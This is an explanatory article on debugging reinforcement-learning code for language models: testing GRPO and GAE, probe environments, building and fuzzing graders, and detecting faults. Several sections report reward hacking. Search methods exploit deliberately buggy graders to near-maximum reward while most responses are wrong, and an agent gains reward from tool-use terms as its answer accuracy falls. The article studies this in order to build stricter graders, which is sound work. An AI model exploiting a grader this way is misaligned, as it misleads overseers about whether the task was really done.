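The simplest test gives a function a small input and compares the output with a value worked out by hand. For example, GRPO should turn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. A convenient input can hide an error, though:

| Test input | Error it hides | Better input |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | Missing discount | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| All predicted values are zero | Values leaking in from the next episode | A different value at each step |
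| One episode | Missing or late end-of-episode mask | Two episodes in a row |
| One prompt | Responses grouped across prompts | One easy and one hard prompt |
| Responses of equal length | Padding in the loss, wrong averaging rule | Very different lengths |

It is easy to group rewards incorrectly. Lambert's GRPO code cuts the list of rewards into rows of $G$, which works only if responses to the same prompt are next to each other. Suppose $G = 2$, and both responses to an easy prompt are right while both responses to a hard one are wrong. All four advantages should be zero. But if the list alternates between the prompts, the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, and each row contains one response to each prompt. The advantages become +1 and −1, so training encourages responses only because their prompt was easy.

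Some errors make the gradients wrong without changing the loss or any value used to compute it. One example is omitting the step in Lambert's PPO code that blocks gradients from flowing through the advantages and the value function's targets. To detect this, a test has to compute the gradient of the policy loss and check that none of it reaches the value function through the advantages.

Programmers can also compare their code with a second implementation, as in differential testing, but the two may rest on different assumptions. Lambert's short GAE function, for example, assumes one uninterrupted response. In a conversation with tool calls, it would treat each token of tool output as another step, so little of the final reward would reach the earlier turns.

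Tests against hand-computed values can't catch a programmer's misunderstanding of the formula. They also can't catch a training loop that passes arguments to a correct function in the wrong order.

### Properties that hold for every input

A property test states a rule and lets a program look for inputs that break it. Ray's study of graders used Hypothesis, a Python library that generates such inputs. Useful rules for GRPO or GAE code include:

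- Swapping two responses' rewards swaps their advantages.
- Raising one response's reward never lowers its own advantage.
- Changing a reward in one episode or group doesn't affect advantages in another.
- Changing a reward before step $t$ doesn't affect the advantage at step $t$.
- Adding padding changes neither the loss nor its gradient.

The second rule says "never lowers" because GRPO's advantages can stop rising. If $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, the derivative of a response's advantage with respect to its own reward is

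$$\frac{\partial \hat{A}_i}{\partial R_i} = \frac{G - 1 - \hat{A}_i^2}{G\,\sigma}$$

No advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, so the derivative of a response's advantage with respect to its own reward is never negative. It is zero when all the other rewards are equal. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 therefore give the last response the same advantage as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. A test that required the advantage to increase whenever the reward did would fail on correct code.

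The third and fourth rules apply only before advantages are normalized over the batch, because normalization deliberately mixes episodes. They detect a missing end-of-episode mask without requiring the correct advantages. But a function that always returned zero would satisfy all five rules, as would one that doubled every advantage, so the code also needs tests against hand-computed values.

### Tiny training problems

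The next step is to run the whole training loop on problems so small that the correct result is obvious. Andy Jones recommends this in the blog post *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain*. tsvikas, in *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, turned the problems into code and quotes Jones's objection to standard beginner tasks such as balancing a pole, which give at best a noisy indication of whether the code works. Each of Jones's problems adds one component to those already tested:

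| Problem | Correct result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one step, reward 1 | Predicted value of 1 | Value loss and optimizer |
| One action, one step, reward equal to the observation (+1 or −1) | Values of +1 and −1 | Whether the network uses its input |
| One action, two steps, reward 1 at the end | Values of $\gamma$ and 1 | Discounting |
| Two actions, one step, rewards +1 and −1 | The policy chooses the action that pays | Advantages and policy update |
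| Two actions, reward depends on action and observation | The right action for each observation | Policy and value function together |

A wrong result often points to the error. If the code has no end-of-episode mask, the value in the first problem satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma V$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it climbs to 10 instead of 1. *Probe Environments*, in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library AgileRL, stores the correct values with each problem so that a script can check the results automatically.

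In the two-action problem, the test should check which action the policy chooses, because the logged reward rises even if the code has flipped the reward's sign.

AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* offers a similar series for language models trained with PPO. The model must first produce a fixed digit, then a digit that depends on the prompt, then the answer to a sum, and then a series of moves in a navigation task. In the second problem, the prompts 1, 2 and 3 require the answers 2, 3 and 1. A model that ignores its prompt can't get more than a third of these right. If a model solves the first problem but stays at one-third accuracy on the second, the code may be pairing responses with the wrong prompts.

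A similar problem can test the KL penalty. Every reward is zero, the policy starts at 50% for each of two tokens, and the reference model gives them 80% and 20%. A working penalty moves the policy to 80% on the first token. With the wrong sign, the policy moves away from the reference, and with K1 in the loss, it drifts at random. K3 in the loss also moves the policy to 80%, so this test can't distinguish it from a correct gradient.

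domrigby, in *Debugging RL, Without the Agonising Pain*, a set of reading notes on Jones's post, adds that tests should run in seconds and shouldn't depend on the random seed. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also recommends toy problems with known optimal returns, because they reveal any extreme bugs. They miss most errors of scale, though, and one-step problems can't reveal errors that depend on episode length or time limits.

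### Known answers for graders

None of these tests checks whether the reward is right. A grader needs its own set of responses with known grades, including correct, wrong, empty and reformatted ones. For a problem whose answer is 1/2, the set might include:

| Response | Correct reward | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | 1 | Reading stops at the first closing brace |
| `\boxed{0.5}` | 1 | Comparing answers only as text |
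| Boxes 5, notices a mistake, boxes 1/2 | 1 | Reading the first box |
| Mentions 1/2, then boxes 1/3 | 0 | Searching the whole response |
| Nothing, or an empty box | 0 | Treating a missing answer as a match |
| Stops before reaching an answer | 0, or left out | Falling back on an intermediate number |

To build the set, the programmer must also decide how to handle unclear cases. Verma gives a strict extractor that returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box. This avoids guessing which box holds the final answer, but it rejects the response in which the model corrected its own mistake.

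A grader that falls back on the last number in the text can grade the wrong number, though the logs look better because it extracts an answer from almost every response. Verma describes an evaluation in which a model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached the boxed answer, so the fallback graded an intermediate number and the model seemed broken. With a longer limit, the reasoning mode off and a strict extractor, the trained model scored 90.5% and the original 89.5% on 200 questions, a difference well within the noise.

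### Fuzzing graders

Fuzzing automatically generates many altered inputs to find ones that a program handles wrongly. In June 2026, Ray fuzzed graders for simple arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, in which a model requests an action such as sending an email. The tool calls were in JSON, a text format for structured data.

Ray wrote two versions of each grader, one strict and one deliberately buggy, and ran both on the same responses. The bugs were ordinary shortcuts, such as accepting an arithmetic response if the first number in it was right, or checking only that a tool call had the required fields. Over ten random seeds, the buggy versions accepted 83.2% of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

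Ray also added the missing checks one at a time:

| Grader | Check added | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None | 100 of 120 |
| | Answer must follow a marker | 28 |
| | No contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | Tight numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Tool calls | None | 437 of 500 |
| | Correct tool name | 374 |
| | Correct argument values | 187 |
| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No duplicate fields | 62 |
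| | Nothing outside the JSON object | 0 |

Duplicate fields are a problem because many JSON parsers silently keep only one. If a call lists Ann and then Bob as an email's recipient, the grader may check one name while the email program uses the other. The test for contradictory answers removed no errors here, but each result depends on the order in which Ray added the checks.

The main test sets for tool calls and code contained no correct responses, so they couldn't show whether the strict graders rejected correct ones. A grader that rejected everything would have done just as well. A separate set of 20 programs provides a little evidence on code. The strict code grader accepted all four correct programs and rejected all 16 wrong ones, while the buggy one accepted all 20.

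Ray then tested whether search methods given only the reward would find the bugs. One method kept the highest-reward response templates and altered them. The other, a small policy-gradient learner, chose among fixed templates. In the table, a response counts as correct if the strict grader accepts it.

| Method and task | Reward from buggy grader | Correct after buggy grader | Correct after strict grader |
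|---|---|---|---|
| Template search, arithmetic | 0.967 | 15.4% | 76.2% |
| Template search, tool calls | 1.000 | 15.0% | 79.2% |
| Policy gradient, arithmetic | 0.972 | 16.9% | 90.6% |
| Policy gradient, tool calls | 1.000 | 17.8% | 91.6% |

Both methods got almost the maximum reward from the buggy graders, even though most of their responses were wrong. Ray also notes that reward and correctness matched exactly under the strict graders, but this match was guaranteed because the same grader measured both.

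Another test measured how many tries it took to find a wrong response that the buggy grader accepted. Two were enough in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. The search was probably this fast because of the choice of templates. If 86.9% of them exploit a bug, two random picks include at least one exploit 98% of the time. The search didn't use a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model would find the same bugs in training.

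The existing grader Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct arithmetic responses and 10 of 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the right number but no marked final answer, so Ray's rules count them as wrong. A grader based on SymPy also accepted all 40 correct responses, but none of the wrong ones. The additional responses it rejected in these cases were therefore all wrong, though Ray presents the difference as a tradeoff because the SymPy grader accepts fewer responses overall.

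The third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. It failed to parse all of them, so the perfect score is not evidence that its checks work. Test reports should count parsing failures separately from rejections.

### Checks during a run

Most problems don't show up in the average reward, so Verma also logs the full text of each response, every component of its reward, and whether it was cut off or the grader failed to parse it. The log includes the versions of the reward code and the answer parser too. After fixing a grader, a programmer can regrade old responses without running the model again.

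If the reward doesn't move, Verma recommends checking three things before changing the algorithm: whether responses finish, whether the grader finds an answer in them, and whether rewards differ within groups. In Verma's first run on the number puzzle Countdown, a 256-token limit cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

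The share of groups whose responses all get the same reward shows how much of each batch provides no learning signal. Such groups are not a reliable sign of a collapsed run, although Verma treats them as one and says groups still vary in a run that has mastered its task. If a model solves every problem 95% of the time, all eight responses are correct in 66% of groups. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately is more informative. Many all-correct groups suggest easy problems or a lenient grader, and many all-wrong groups suggest hard problems or a grader that rejects everything.

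For PPO, Lambert recommends watching the share of tokens that the clip affects. If it is above 50%, the policy is changing too fast. A share of 0% is correct if the program makes only one update per batch, but otherwise it can mean that the code is using stale probabilities. The value loss should fall and the KL divergence should rise gradually.

The programmer should also read the responses with the highest and lowest scores. The highest-scoring responses are the most likely to exploit the grader, and the lowest-scoring ones may be correct answers that it rejected. To estimate how common errors are, the programmer should also grade a random sample independently, by hand or with different software. If none of 100 randomly chosen accepted responses was wrongly accepted, the true error rate among accepted responses is probably below 3%. The programmer can reuse the saved responses for the test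 that edits the reasoning and regrades.

### Automatic fault detection

Some tools look for faults without running the program. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) examined 761 GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts and found 27 real faults of 11 types, such as never exploring or failing to detect the end of an episode. In a survey of 19 practitioners, each type was familiar to at least 37%.

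Nikanjam and colleagues' checker, DRLinter, turns source code into a graph of its main parts and looks for missing or wrong ones. It found the faults in all 15 programs that the researchers had broken on purpose. On six real programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. Six programs are too few for a precise estimate, and the checker handles only deep Q-networks written with particular libraries. It also can't check whether a reward is right. Three survey participants mentioned problems with defining the task, including its reward, but the researchers didn't count these as program faults.

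Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by planting faults and counting how many the tests detect. Thomas and colleagues built a tool for this, μPRL, which retrains an agent with a changed setting and compares it with the original. Its tests are starting situations, such as the initial angle of a pole. In a lunar-landing game with PPO, situations chosen to be difficult exposed a changed discount factor in 67% of comparisons, while easy ones exposed it in 10%. For one algorithm on a simulated humanoid, even difficult situations exposed only 17% of the planted faults on average. Checking an agent's final performance therefore often misses faults in its training code. μPRL doesn't yet plant errors in the reward scale.

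Programmers can apply the same idea to their own tests by adding a bug and checking that some test fails:

| Planted bug | Hand-computed advantages | Property tests | Tiny problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in the loss | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Every advantage doubled | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| No end-of-episode mask | Detected with two episodes | Detected | Detected |
| Groups mixed across prompts | Detected with two prompts | Detected | Missed |
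| Grader accepts wrong answers | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested automatic fault detection during training. They planted 16 types of fault in runs on an arithmetic-style task, including inflated rewards, noisy advantages and credit assigned to the wrong step. Their benchmark contains 320 runs with obvious faults, 448 with subtler ones and 11 normal runs. The detector, RFT-FM, learns how signals such as reward, KL divergence and response length behave in normal runs and flags runs that deviate.

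| Measure | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty runs detected | 78.75% | 58.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 99.60% | 99.62% |
| F1 score for detection | 87.96% | 73.88% |
| F1 score for naming the fault | 85.51% | 42.16% |

The F1 score, which combines the first two rows, is misleading here because nearly all the runs were faulty. A detector that flagged every run would have scored about 98%. The results imply one false alarm in each column, which is about 9% of the 11 normal runs. If only 10 of 100 runs had a subtle fault, a detector with these rates would raise about six correct alarms and eight false ones.

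RFT-FM was weakest on the faults closest to advantage code. It detected only 48% of the obvious faults in value estimates, advantages and delayed credit, and 57% of the subtle ones. Real bugs may be even harder to detect, because the benchmark kept only runs in which the planted fault had left its expected trace. The detector also needs normal runs for comparison, so a bug that has always been in the code would look normal.

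Automatic repair worked poorly. When a language model changed the training settings in response to each diagnosis, the detector's measure of abnormality fell in 46.25% of cases, and the median case got 5.84% worse. Changing settings also can't correct a wrong line of code.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Verma shows how to trace a symptom to its cause in an agent that answered questions by calling a search tool. The agent's reward was the sum of five terms: the overlap between its answer and the correct one, a bonus for using retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

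At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, while the training reward had risen to about 0.50. At step 1,302, responses became very long and training collapsed. Verma says reward and accuracy started to diverge at that step, but they had clearly done so by step 1,000.

The first thing to check is whether the drop is real. With 500 questions in each evaluation, a drop of 6.9 points would be about 2.6 standard errors, but with 100 it would be only 1.2. If the drop is real, comparing the logged correctness component with independent grades of the same training responses narrows down the cause:

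| Logged correctness | Independent grades | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Other reward terms outweigh correctness |
| Rises | Fall | The policy is exploiting the grader |
| Rises | Rise | Overfitting, or a difference between training and evaluation |

One example of the last cause is a program that formats prompts differently in evaluation than in training. Verma suggests looking for formatting errors that are common in evaluation but absent in training.

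Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the collapse returned at step 1,416. The reward components explained the collapse better. At step 1,000, about 88% of answers used retrieved text and the agent made about one search per question. The agent did well on every measure except answer accuracy, and the reward function gave it credit for that behavior whether or not the answer was right.

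For example, suppose a wrong answer has an overlap of 0 and earns 0.5 from the other terms, while a partly correct one has an overlap of 0.4 and earns nothing else. Adding the terms gives 0.5 and 0.4, so training prefers the wrong answer. Verma's solution was to make the other terms depend on correctness:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the overlap, $B$ is the sum of the other terms, and $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. The wrong answer now gets 0, and the partly correct one still gets 0.4.

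A property test that checks that raising $F$ never lowers the reward would fail on this formula, because near $F = 1$ the reward falls as $F$ rises if $B$ is below about −1.08. If the penalties add up to −2, a fully correct answer earns −0.46, less than a wrong one, so the penalties have to stay small. The formula also removes the penalty for malformed tool calls when the answer is completely wrong, so a model that rarely succeeds gets little help in learning to use its tools.

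Verma later trained the agent without this dependence on correctness. That run did worse than the run with it but didn't collapse. This is evidence that the additive reward caused the accuracy to fall, but the collapse at step 1,302 probably had another cause as well.
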